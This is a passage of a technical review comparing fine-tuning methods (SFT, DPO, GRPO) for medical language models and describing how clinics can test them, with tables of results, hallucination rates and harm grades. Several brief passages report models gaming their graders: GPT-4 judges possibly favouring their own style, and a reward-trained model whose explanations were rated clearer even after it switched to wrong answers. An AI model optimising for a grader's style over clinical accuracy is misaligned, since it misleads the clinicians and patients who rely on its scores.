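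Other studies suggest that DPO has an effect beyond that of extra training. When Rafailov and colleagues gave a model further SFT on preferred summaries, it did not improve significantly, and Liu, Ni and colleagues had a similar result with summaries of patients' notes. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that read medical images as well as text, reports an experiment that varied the number of passes through the data. Additional training alone did not explain the gains. The 2025 study did not include this kind of check, so DPO probably contributed something there too, but how much is unknown.

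### Why DPO might have helped

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, whereas DPO lets the model recognise more complex patterns by contrasting good and bad answers. They did not test this hypothesis. A test might use messages whose wording is misleading, such as a refill request that mentions last year's chest pain, or a worrying message with no alarming words. If the hypothesis is right, DPO should help most on these messages.

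Deeper comprehension is also a poor explanation for the triage results. Each triage decision had only two possible labels, so SFT on the correct one already makes the other less likely, and the rejected answer adds no information about the message. Yet DPO produced some of its largest gains on triage by staff member. More training, or a loss that puts more weight on the cases a model still gets wrong, would explain these gains at least as well.

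The exam questions do add some information, because the model learns that a particular wrong answer is wrong. In the logged DPO run, the correct answer became more likely relative to the wrong one in 83% of held-out pairs. But the final Llama3 model wrote a correct answer to only 36% of the test questions. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their much smaller model.

### Grading by GPT-4 and by one physician

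GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the models' summaries. A model trained to write more like GPT-4 could score higher because GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style, even if the summaries were no more useful to a physician. DPO could increase this bias, because every pair contrasted GPT-4's writing with that of Llama2, a weaker model. No physician graded the summaries, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from style.

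*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found this problem in models that read medical images. When the researchers used reference answers as the preferred ones, the models got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones by relying on differences in style, but their clinical accuracy did not improve.

The triage task used Savage's labels for both training and testing, so the scores measure how closely a model reproduces one physician's decisions. That could be useful in a clinic that wants to apply a single policy. But without a second reader, the study couldn't measure whether other physicians would agree with the labels.

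The physicians who graded the exam answers were also among the study's authors, who do not report whether the graders knew which model wrote each answer. The two graders agreed closely, which is reassuring, but shared expectations could have influenced both.

### The omitted task and the inconsistent figures

The 2024 version had a fifth task that the published paper leaves out. The models had to use three laboratory values to decide which of three diagnoses explained a patient's low blood sodium. All 1,200 cases used the same text apart from the numbers. Neither method helped significantly. Llama3's F1 score was 0.18 before training, 0.18 after SFT and 0.27 after DPO (p = 0.79), while Mistral's was 0.18 before training and 0.16 after each method. If these scores are averages over the three diagnoses, they are close to the 0.17 that a program would get by always giving the same diagnosis.

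SFT failed at working out a diagnosis from three numbers, which is a narrow task with clear criteria. Without that task, the urinary cases are the only evidence for the claim about simple tasks.

The published paper also contains several inconsistencies:

- A table gives 700 urinary cases, but the text describes 800, and the sizes of the four sets add up to 800.
- Mistral's F1 for triage by staff member after SFT is 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. The lower figure fits the sensitivity and specificity better, and 0.58 is also Llama3's score, so it may be a copying error.
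- DPO takes 2 to 3 times as much computing as SFT according to the abstract, and 2 to 4 times according to the main text.
- The text refers readers to an appendix for the triage sensitivities and specificities, but the list of appendices describes that file as Python code.

None of these alters the main result, but the last one makes the missed emergencies easy to overlook. The paper also says that OpenAI and other leading companies did not offer DPO, although OpenAI's guide covers it.

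The paper's timings are more useful than the disputed ratio. On one NVIDIA A100 data-centre card, 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO on the urinary cases, and 50 and 160 minutes on the summaries. Because DPO came after SFT, running both took 70 minutes for the urinary cases and 210 for the summaries, or 3.5 and 4.2 times as long as SFT alone. Trying all 12 DPO combinations on the summaries would take about 32 hours. Most hospitals could afford that, and it would probably cost less than having physicians write or check several thousand examples.

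### Would larger models give the same result?

Savage and colleagues list two limitations. First, they relied on synthetic data, which can introduce bias and lacks the variety of real records, and they ask others to repeat the work with real records. Second, neither model had more than 10 billion parameters. They expect the same trend in larger models, but their only evidence is the results from these two. In the 2024 version, they explain that cost prevented them from testing larger models. Tuning one 7-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU, while full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 16 A100s.

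The trend may not hold for larger models. A larger model is more likely to start with a high score, which leaves less room for either method to improve it. It could probably apply the two-part rule for a urinary infection from a good prompt. But a stronger model may also have more knowledge for DPO to bring out. Comparing two models of similar size can't show which effect would be larger, and even these two responded differently on urgency.

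### What a clinic can take from the study

The urinary case result is good evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a small model a clear written rule, at least when the cases are this tidy. The exam and staff-triage results are reasonable evidence that DPO can further improve a model after a short round of SFT. They don't establish that DPO is better than more SFT, or that a task's complexity determines which method to use.

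A clinic can run the missing comparison itself by training two versions of its best SFT model, one with more SFT and one with DPO. Both should get the same computing time and the same number of settings to try. For a Yes or No label, the rejected answer that DPO needs is the opposite label. The clinic should then adjust each version's cut-off so that both raise the same number of false alarms, and count the urgent messages each one misses. It should also test the untuned model, because the untuned Llama3 missed the fewest urgent messages in this study.

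## What other comparisons of training methods found

Savage and colleagues tested small models, mostly on synthetic text, and did not try reinforcement learning. Other groups have since used real hospital records and models of up to 27 billion weights. Only one of these studies compared SFT, DPO and GRPO directly on clinical decisions. DPO cut its model's score on the initial diagnosis by more than half. The GRPO model scored slightly higher than the others on automatic scoring, but physicians preferred the answers of the model trained only with SFT.

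### Four methods on one hospital's infertility records

That study, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, appeared in November 2025 and used 8,201 patient records from West China Second University Hospital. The model received nine facts about each patient, including her age, two hormone levels, an ultrasound report and her medical history. It had to write out its reasoning and then fill in five fields: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis in free text, one of 11 treatments, one of 12 drug schedules for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of the hormone gonadotropin. The treatments were versions of IVF (fertilising eggs in a dish), ICSI (injecting a single sperm into an egg) and PGT (testing embryos' genes before transfer).

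The five decisions came from the records. A language model wrote the reasoning for the training examples, imitating six sample cases that two expert physicians had prepared.

The researchers started from OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model that scored far below its general counterpart on journal cases in the comparison described earlier. They ran SFT for ten passes over 80% of the records, and the other three methods built on the resulting model.

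For DPO and GRPO, the researchers assembled 1,678 cases and trained on 80% of them. The full set included 50 cases involving two rare treatments, 628 from categories that the SFT model often confused, and a general mixture of 1,000. In the general mixture, the SFT model had got both the treatment and drug schedule right in 300 cases and at least one of them wrong in 700. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the reference answer and the rejected one was whatever the SFT model had written. GRPO's reward covered the treatment and drug schedule (30% each) and the infertility type and dose (20% each). It did not cover the initial diagnosis or the reasoning.

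In the fourth method, guideline prompting, the researchers added physicians' decision rules to the SFT model's prompt and instructed the model to use them only when unsure. This did not change the model's weights.

| Measure | SFT | Guideline prompting | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment, accuracy | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
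| Drug schedule, accuracy | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Initial diagnosis, full match | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average dose error (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

GRPO's lead over SFT in average accuracy is tiny. The percentages fit a test set of 821 cases, in which GRPO matched the recorded treatment 22 more times than SFT but the recorded drug schedule 11 fewer times. This is a net gain of 11 decisions out of 2,463. The researchers ran no significance tests on the automatic scores.

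None of the models learned much about drug schedules. Their F1 scores, averaged equally over the 12 schedules, were all below 9%. If one schedule accounted for 64% of cases, a program that always chose it would score about 6.5%. The researchers point out that several schedules can suit the same patient, so a choice that differs from the record isn't necessarily a mistake.

They also highlight GRPO's gains on rare treatments. The largest was for PGT-M, which tests embryos for single-gene diseases. The F1 score rose from 56% to 77%, with 10 of 16 cases found instead of 7. For standard ICSI, a more common treatment, GRPO found fewer cases than SFT, 52 of 96 compared with 61.

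### Why DPO may have damaged the diagnosis

The fall in diagnosis scores is too large to be due to chance, and it followed only one pass through about 1,340 pairs, with beta at 0.3. The most likely cause is how the researchers built the pairs.

Many of the rejected answers were right. In at least 300 pairs, the SFT model chose the recorded treatment and drug schedule. The researchers did not select cases by initial diagnosis, and the SFT model named at least one recorded diagnosis in 87% of test cases, so most rejected answers probably contained a correct diagnosis. When the wording of that diagnosis differed from the record's, DPO trained the model away from a correct statement.

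The two answers in a pair may also have been too similar. The SFT model had trained on most of these cases ten times, so its answers probably closely resembled the reference answers. Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs can cause displacement. The study's own researchers blame long stretches of shared text, which left the diagnosis with little influence on the training. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* describes a related problem in models that read images, where ordinary DPO spreads its reward over the whole response and little of it reaches the medical phrases.

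Nobody has tested these explanations on the infertility model. The researchers conclude that preference-based training alone cannot support reliable clinical reasoning, but their result comes from one set of preference pairs and one reported group of settings, which is too little evidence for such a broad claim. The result does show that a clinic should check that its model's answers are wrong before using them as rejected answers.

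Some of the test data may also have been used for training. According to the methods section, the researchers built the 1,678 cases by running the SFT model on both the training and test sets. If they then scored the models on the same test set, DPO and GRPO had already trained on some of the answers, which would favour both methods over SFT. This could easily account for GRPO's 11 extra correct decisions, and it would make DPO's failure on diagnosis more striking.

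The comparison with guideline prompting doesn't show whether to tune or to prompt, because the prompted model had already been tuned with SFT. The results include neither the untuned model nor a frontier model with a good prompt.

### What the physicians preferred

Specialists in reproductive medicine then compared the SFT model's answers, the GRPO model's answers and the physician's original plan for 100 cases, without knowing the source of each. They did not review answers from DPO or guideline prompting, so the study has no clinical judgement of DPO's answers.

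The reviewers picked SFT's answer as the best in 51.2% of choices, GRPO's in 26.2% and the original plan in 22.7%. Their ratings were much closer together:

| Rating | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.048 |
| Feasibility of the plan, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.045 |
| Diagnostic accuracy, out of 5 | 4.04 | 3.99 | Not significant |
| Hallucination | 18.6% | 15.0% | Not reported |

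The effect sizes were small, at 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility. If the rating differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 would mean that SFT received the higher feasibility rating in about 60% of cases. When raters must choose one answer, a small but consistent difference like this can become a two-to-one preference. A clinic might care more about GRPO's lower rate of invented or irrelevant statements than about SFT's slightly clearer reasoning.

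The researchers think the model's reasoning got worse with GRPO because the reward didn't score it. SFT had trained the model on every word of the reference reasoning, whereas GRPO rewarded any text that led to the right fields. The ratings fit this explanation, although GRPO also improved the initial diagnosis, which the reward didn't score either.

The low share for the original plans is weak evidence that either model treats infertility better than a physician. Physicians write records for colleagues and often leave out their reasons, while the models gave full explanations. Reviewers who value an explanation could prefer the model's answer even when its plan is no better. The review also did not measure whether any plan would have led to a pregnancy.

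### Rewarding the explanation as well as the answer

If GRPO neglects reasoning because it goes unrewarded, rewarding it may help. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, using general Qwen3 models of four sizes. They trained the models with SFT on 7,112 psychiatry questions from public exam collections, then with one of two forms of GRPO on the same questions. The standard form rewarded only the correct option. In their own form, ClinMPO, a second model scored the explanation. It gave up to 10 points for clinical content, such as symptoms, alternative diagnoses and treatment, and added or subtracted one point each for clarity and organisation.

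| Model size | Untuned | SFT | Standard GRPO | ClinMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.06% | 23.49% | 23.83% | 24.29% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.81% | 26.19% | 25.85% | 26.83% |
| 4 billion | 24.76% | 28.09% | 28.61% | 30.40% |
| 8 billion | 28.27% | 30.69% | 31.03% | 32.35% |

SFT and standard GRPO scored about the same. On the 1,737 test questions, GRPO got six more right than SFT at the largest size and six fewer at 1.7 billion weights. ClinMPO scored highest at every size but never led SFT by more than 2.3 points. Lin and colleagues report significance tests only against the untuned models. If the tuned models' correct answers overlap with each other as little as ClinMPO's did with the untuned model's, a gap would have to be about three points to be statistically significant.

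The test set included only questions that fewer than 9 of 13 language models had answered correctly, and the untuned Qwen3-8B was one of the 13. A missing answer counted as wrong, and one of the models had answered only a third of the questions. This method selects for hard questions, and probably for some with a wrong answer key. Senior medical students averaged 30.85%. The models' scores are a poor guide to how they would do on ordinary psychiatric cases, and the study used no patient records.

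Three clinicians compared explanations from the untuned 8-billion-parameter model and its ClinMPO version on 521 questions. Clinical errors decreased in 49% of cases and increased in 22%. The clinicians did not see answers from models trained with SFT or standard GRPO, so their ratings can't confirm or contradict those of the infertility specialists.

Worryingly, when ClinMPO changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the clinicians still rated the new explanation clearer and better organised on average. The scoring model may be part of the reason. Where neither the model nor the clinicians scored a tie, its ranking of the explanations matched theirs on clarity in all 152 cases, but on clinical accuracy in only 147 of 205. Rewarding explanations can therefore improve the writing more reliably than the clinical accuracy, even when most of the points are for content.

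### Google's advice on SFT and reinforcement learning

The *MedGemma Technical Report* includes four tuning experiments that Google ran to show how developers could adapt its models. In three, Google used SFT to train the 4-billion-parameter model on images. In the fourth, it used reinforcement learning to train the 27-billion-parameter model on patient records.

| Task | Method | Before | After |
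|---|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports (overlap with radiologists' findings) | SFT | 29.5 | 30.3 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung (F1) | SFT | 59.7 | 71.5 |
| Classifying tissue samples (F1) | SFT | 32.8 | 94.5 |
| Answering questions about patient records (accuracy) | Reinforcement learning | 86.3% | 93.6% |

According to Google, only the X-ray reports strictly needed SFT, because the model had to learn the radiologists' unstated reporting style. It is easier to show a style with examples than to write a rule that scores it. Either SFT or reinforcement learning would work for the other three tasks, and the choice depends on the amount of data, the difficulty of the task and how much the new data differ from what the model has already seen. Google also reports that reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT when it trained MedGemma on images, but it does not compare the two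 methods on any of these four tasks.

On patient records, the model roughly halved its error rate and beat OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.5%. But the records were simulated and contained no clinical notes. The training questions came from 42 simulated patients and the test questions from 19 others, and both sets used the same 42 question types. Software could also check every answer, whereas real notes would make both the questions and the scoring harder.

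SFT improved results on the tissue task by more than 60 points and on the X-ray reports by less than one. Most differences between training methods are small compared with that range, so a clinic may learn more by checking how badly the untuned model does than by debating which method to use.

### Rare diseases and self-written questions

In *RSIMed*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested larger models on real records. They trained general Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion weights to diagnose rare diseases from hospital admissions. For SFT, they gave the untuned model each patient's diagnosis and had it write reasoning that led to that diagnosis. Software discarded attempts in which the model mentioned having been given the answer.

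They then used a form of GRPO in which a frozen copy of the untuned model wrote new questions throughout training, based on passages from medical sources. The questions were meant to be ones that the model in training would get right about half the time, because a model learns nothing from GRPO when all its answers to a question earn the same reward.

| Training of the 27-billion-weight model | Rare-disease diagnosis | HealthBench Professional |
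|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 0.291 |
| SFT only | 42.1% | 0.290 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.0% | 0.303 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 0.280 |

On diagnosis, SFT and reinforcement learning worked much better together than either did alone. With the 9-billion-parameter model, SFT raised accuracy only from 26.1% to 28.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.8%. With another model, SFT alone was enough to beat the best untuned GPT-5.6 setting, which scored 39.9%, so how much each stage contributes evidently depends on the model.

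Dai and colleagues also ran a control that most of the other studies lack. They trained the 27-billion-weight SFT model further, using reinforcement learning on only the labelled training cases. Accuracy first rose from 42.1% to 46.3%, so changing the method helped even without new cases, but accuracy then fell to 13.3%. When they used a fixed pool of 15,000 generated questions, accuracy peaked at 44.1% and fell to 35.9%. A clinic that tries reinforcement learning with a small labelled set should save the model often and stop when held-out accuracy begins to fall.

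The diagnostic gains hardly carried over to other clinical work. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 consultation, writing and research tasks written by physicians. Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score from 0.291 to 0.303, while the version that was best at diagnosis scored lowest, at 0.280. These results have no confidence intervals, so differences this small could be noise. Training on questions written by four other models, including GPT-5.5, led to scores between 0.289 and 0.308, so the questions the model wrote itself had no clear advantage on these tasks.

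A language model, GPT-5.5-Chat, graded both tests, and no clinician reviewed the diagnoses. GPT-5.5-Chat also rated about 84% of the accepted self-written questions as valid. Few clinics could justify the hardware for sorting messages, since the main training run used four NVIDIA B200 data-centre cards for 222 hours, and writing and grading questions required additional hardware.

### DPO on larger models and medical images

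There is little evidence on DPO in models with more than 10 billion weights. *DongYuan* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to diagnose digestive disorders using a combination of Chinese and Western medicine, first with SFT on 4,000 examples and then with DPO on the preferences of clinical experts. Because DPO again followed SFT, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the extra training and data.

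The survey *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that preference training improved radiology reports over SFT alone, mainly by reducing invented findings. This is a second-hand summary, and the models involved read images, so they can invent findings in ways that a text model can't.

*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* compares the methods more fairly. The researchers used the same answers as the preferred answers in DPO and the reference answers in SFT, and they searched for the best settings for each method separately. SFT's score ranged from 0.37 to 0.45 depending only on the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. That 0.08 difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in the studies above, so tuning one method more carefully than the other can change which one scores higher.

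### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes text-only studies from earlier sections. Results for a second training stage are compared with SFT alone unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Task | Model size (billions) | Data | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues | Urinary infection | 7 and 8 | Synthetic cases | SFT and DPO level | Physicians' labels |
| Savage and colleagues | Open exam questions | 7 and 8 | Licensing exam | DPO after SFT | Physicians |
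| Savage and colleagues | Short summaries | 7 and 8 | Synthetic notes | DPO after SFT, by a little | GPT-4 |
| Savage and colleagues | Who should reply | 7 and 8 | Real messages | DPO after SFT | One physician's labels |
| Savage and colleagues | Urgency | 7 and 8 | Real messages | Depends on model and measure | One physician's labels |
| Rahman and colleagues | Exam questions | 0.1 | Public question sets | DPO after SFT, by 1.4 points | Answer key |
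| Seethakantha and colleagues | Instructions for patients | 8 | Hospital records | DPO halved errors; SFT doubled them | Human reviewers |
| Infertility study | Type, treatment and drug schedule | 8 | Real records | GRPO, by 0.45 points; DPO below SFT | Recorded decisions |
| Infertility study | Initial diagnosis | 8 | Real records | GRPO; DPO far behind | Model judge |
| Infertility study | Best overall answer | 8 | Real records | SFT over GRPO; DPO not reviewed | Physicians |
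| Lin and colleagues | Psychiatry questions | 0.6 to 8 | Public exam questions | ClinMPO; SFT and GRPO level | Answer key |
| *MedGemma Technical Report* | Questions about records | 27 | Simulated records | Reinforcement learning over no tuning; SFT not tested | Software |
| Dai and colleagues | Rare-disease diagnosis | 9 and 27 | Real records | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Model judge |
| Dai and colleagues | Physician-written tasks | 27 | HealthBench Professional | Reinforcement learning alone, by about a point | Model judge |

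A second training stage after SFT usually raises the score on the task it trains for. In most of these studies, that stage also involved extra training, new data or both, so the method does not account for all of the gain. The control by Dai and colleagues is the clearest sign that reinforcement learning itself contributes to the gain, but it covers only one task and one model.

DPO's results vary more than those of the other methods and seem to depend on what is used as the rejected answer. DPO worked for Savage and colleagues when the rejected answer was the wrong label, and for Seethakantha and colleagues when it was a draft with statements that software had flagged as unsupported. It failed in the infertility study, where the rejected answer was anything the model had written.

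The only evidence that clinicians prefer SFT while automatic scores favour the other methods is a review of 100 cases from one hospital. When physicians graded exam answers for Savage and colleagues, DPO scored higher. No study in the table tests DPO on a model with more than 8 billion weights, and none has clinicians compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same patients. SFT remains the sensible first step for the clinic's messages.

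## Testing a tuned model before clinical use

A hospital should begin with quick tests on stored questions and involve patients only at the end, so that it can drop a poor model before clinicians spend weeks reviewing its output. The table lists the tests in roughly that order. The hospital should run checks on refusals and harmful requests alongside these tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
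|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether tuning damaged the model's medical knowledge | Whether the model does the local task well |
| Conversations scored against a rubric | Whether free-text answers cover what physicians expect | Whether local clinicians would agree with the scores |
| Clinicians' review of errors | How many errors the text contains and how much harm they could do | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
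| The hospital's own records | Accuracy on local cases, overall and for groups of patients | Accuracy at another hospital, or after practice changes |
| Silent running | Accuracy and reliability on live messages | How staff would react to the output |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better when staff use the model | Harms too rare for the size of the trial |

### Exam questions

MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, no longer separates the best models. Vals AI, a company that compares models, has stopped running it on new releases (*MedQA*, 2026). In its final ranking, from April 2026, OpenAI's o1 (96.52%) led the newer GPT-5.1 (96.38%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (96.37%). On the standard test set of 1,273 questions, the gap between first and third place would be about two questions. Some answers marked wrong may be correct, since *From Small to Large* (2026) notes that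 widely used test sets contain wrong labels.

Other exams have the same problem as MedQA. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of medical benchmarks, ran eight models on eight shortlisted tests and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores were too close to the maximum.

Small tuned models still score low enough on MedQA for the exam to show differences between them, but a higher score is poor evidence that a model will do better in a clinic. Several medical models described earlier improved on exams but got worse on clinical text, including the hospital records in MR-Bench. MedQA is more useful for detecting problems in training, which are likely if the tuned model scores well below its starting model.

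Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, can also raise a score. *Med42* (2024) used software to compare its tuning examples with the test questions by meaning, and found that 73 MedQA questions, or 5.7%, closely resembled something in the tuning data. Leaving these out lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. *MedPsy* (2026) found MedQA training questions in the test set of another exam, MedXpertQA, but removing the overlaps hardly changed the scores and did not change the models' ranking.

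Those checks cover only the data used for tuning. The exam may also be in the starting model's pretraining data, which most developers don't publish. To check for this, testers can give the model the name of the exam and the first part of a question. If the model completes the question word for word, it has probably memorised it. *From Small to Large* uses another approach, removing the answer options to see how much each model depended on them. A clinic can more simply test the model on its own unpublished messages, which are very unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data.

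### Small changes to the prompt

The wording of a question can change a score more than tuning does. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested two medical models that read images, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, and their general-purpose counterparts, Gemma and LLaVA. They gave each model 100 images for each of four diagnoses, half of them positive. They asked about every image using six wordings with nearly the same meaning, with and without the instruction to answer in one word.

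MedGemma got 56 of 100 chest X-rays right when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia", and 75 right when their order was reversed. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.67, which means it found about 6 of the 50 cases of pneumonia with the first order and 25 with the second. It never reported pneumonia in a patient without it in either version, so the order of the options changed only how often it reported the disease when it was present.

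Refusals, which the study defined as any reply that did not clearly give one of the two answers, varied even more. The general model Gemma refused 1% of the time when the options began with "No Pneumonia" and 84% when the question was only whether the image contained pneumonia. When MedGemma no longer had to answer in one word, its refusals across all four diagnoses rose from 1% to 38% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 68% to 36%.

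A steady score can also be misleading. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% on each of the six pneumonia questions because, for any given question, it gave the same answer for every image. It answered no on the two questions that asked it to choose between A and B, and yes on the other four.

These are small models reading images, and a text model that sorts messages may be less fragile. The clinic should still test five or six versions of its instruction on the development messages. If the scores vary widely, the model isn't ready. The clinic should settle on the exact prompt before the final test and count every unusable reply as an error.

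### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

Drafted replies and summaries have no single right answer, so they need a different kind of test. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

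For the patient with a swollen calf after a long flight, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the patient to be seen today, 6 for asking about breathlessness and 4 for plain language. A reply that meets the first and last criteria scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. A clear reply that asks about breathlessness but tells the patient to come in on Friday still scores 50%, even though the delay could be fatal. A clinic that writes its own rubrics should therefore make some criteria compulsory, so that failing one fails the whole reply. PhysicianBench, another test in *InclusionMed*, passes a case only if the model meets every checkpoint.

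HealthBench no longer separates leading models well, so *InclusionMed* left it out. Its successor is HealthBench Professional, the set of 525 tasks that Dai and colleagues used. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations with clinicians, and they cover 50 countries and 26 specialties. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that a model would fail 40% of ordinary questions.

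In November 2026, the *InclusionMed* researchers published results from their own run of the test, in which each model answered every case eight times. They report scores by category, from 0 to 100, adjusted for answer length. The table shows five of the ten models they compared in detail, and the median of all ten.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decision-making | Medical calculation | Safety and ethics |
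|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3 | 41.9 | 27.6 | 23.3 |
| Median of ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

All ten models scored highest on communicating with patients, and all ten scored lower on planning treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (median 59.1). So a pleasant, clear reply is a poor guide to whether the treatment it recommends is right. The models also differ enough to matter when choosing one. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are close on decision-making but 30 points apart on safety and ethics.

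OpenAI wrote the test, sells several of the models that do well on it and uses physicians' rubrics to improve its models, so their high scores may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good answer looks like. Human graders' ratings give the scores some support. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher and found fewer missed warning signs in them. However, OpenAI was studying its own product, and the study measured the quality of written replies but not patient outcomes.

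### Checking the model judge

A clinic can't ask physicians to grade every draft from every version of a model, so it will probably use a model judge for most of the grading. As described earlier, such judges tend to favour longer answers, which is why HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, and they may reward a familiar style or clear writing over clinical accuracy. They can also favour an answer because it comes first or second. Chen et al. (2025) list this position bias among the key challenges in grading medical summaries automatically.

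The clinic can test for most of these faults with about 100 drafts:

- Show each pair of drafts in both orders, and treat it as a tie if the winner changes.
- Add a harmless, empty paragraph to some drafts. Their scores shouldn't rise.
- Change a dose or delete a warning in others. Their scores should fall sharply.
- Have two clinicians grade the same drafts, and compare the judge's agreement with each clinician to their agreement with each other.

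A judge model that misses altered doses is not fit to grade prescriptions, however high its agreement on style. The judge should also come from a different developer than the model that wrote or filtered the training examples.

### Counting errors and grading their harm

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues set out a way to find the incorrect sentences that a rubric score doesn't identify. They used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, trying 18 combinations of prompts and procedures on 25 transcripts each.

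Two doctors checked every sentence in each note against the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also searched the transcript for relevant facts that the note left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
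|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were pure inventions and 56 were negations, which contradicted something true. A reader without the transcript is unlikely to spot a false negation.

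The percentages are less reassuring than they sound, because each note had about 29 sentences. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes and about two major omissions for every three notes. The omission rate also depends on how much small talk the transcripts contain, since every transcript sentence counts towards the total. A clinic should report major errors per note or per reply, because that is what its staff will encounter.

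Asgari and colleagues then grade each major error by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Their scale, adapted from the assessment of medical devices, depends on both the injury and the number of patients:

| Grade | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma |
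| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with no recovery expected soon, or significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury with no recovery expected soon, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with recovery expected soon, or minor upset |
| Minor | Minor injury with recovery expected soon, or minor upset | – |

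They combine this grade with the likelihood of the error, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), to get an overall level of risk. The likelihood is the weak point, because a sample of 25 notes, for example, can't justify a rating of "very low". Even if none of the 25 contains a certain type of error, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes.

The method works well for comparing versions of a system. One revision of the prompt cut major hallucinations over the 25 notes from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change, which made the model list the facts before writing the note, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25, although it had looked sensible. Choosing the best of many versions on the same few transcripts makes the chosen version look better than it is, so the clinic needs new cases for the final count.

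All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product. The paper is a better source for their method than for their conclusion that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. The figures for human errors came from another study, and when their own clinicians wrote notes, those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

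GPT-4 was also a general model, and tuned models may do worse. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used reports on clot-removal procedures in stroke patients and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. The most common error was naming a vessel on the wrong side. These rates are comparable with the rate of 1.47% of sentences only if both studies count in the same way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which published rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the review's 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

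### The hospital's own records, and other hospitals'

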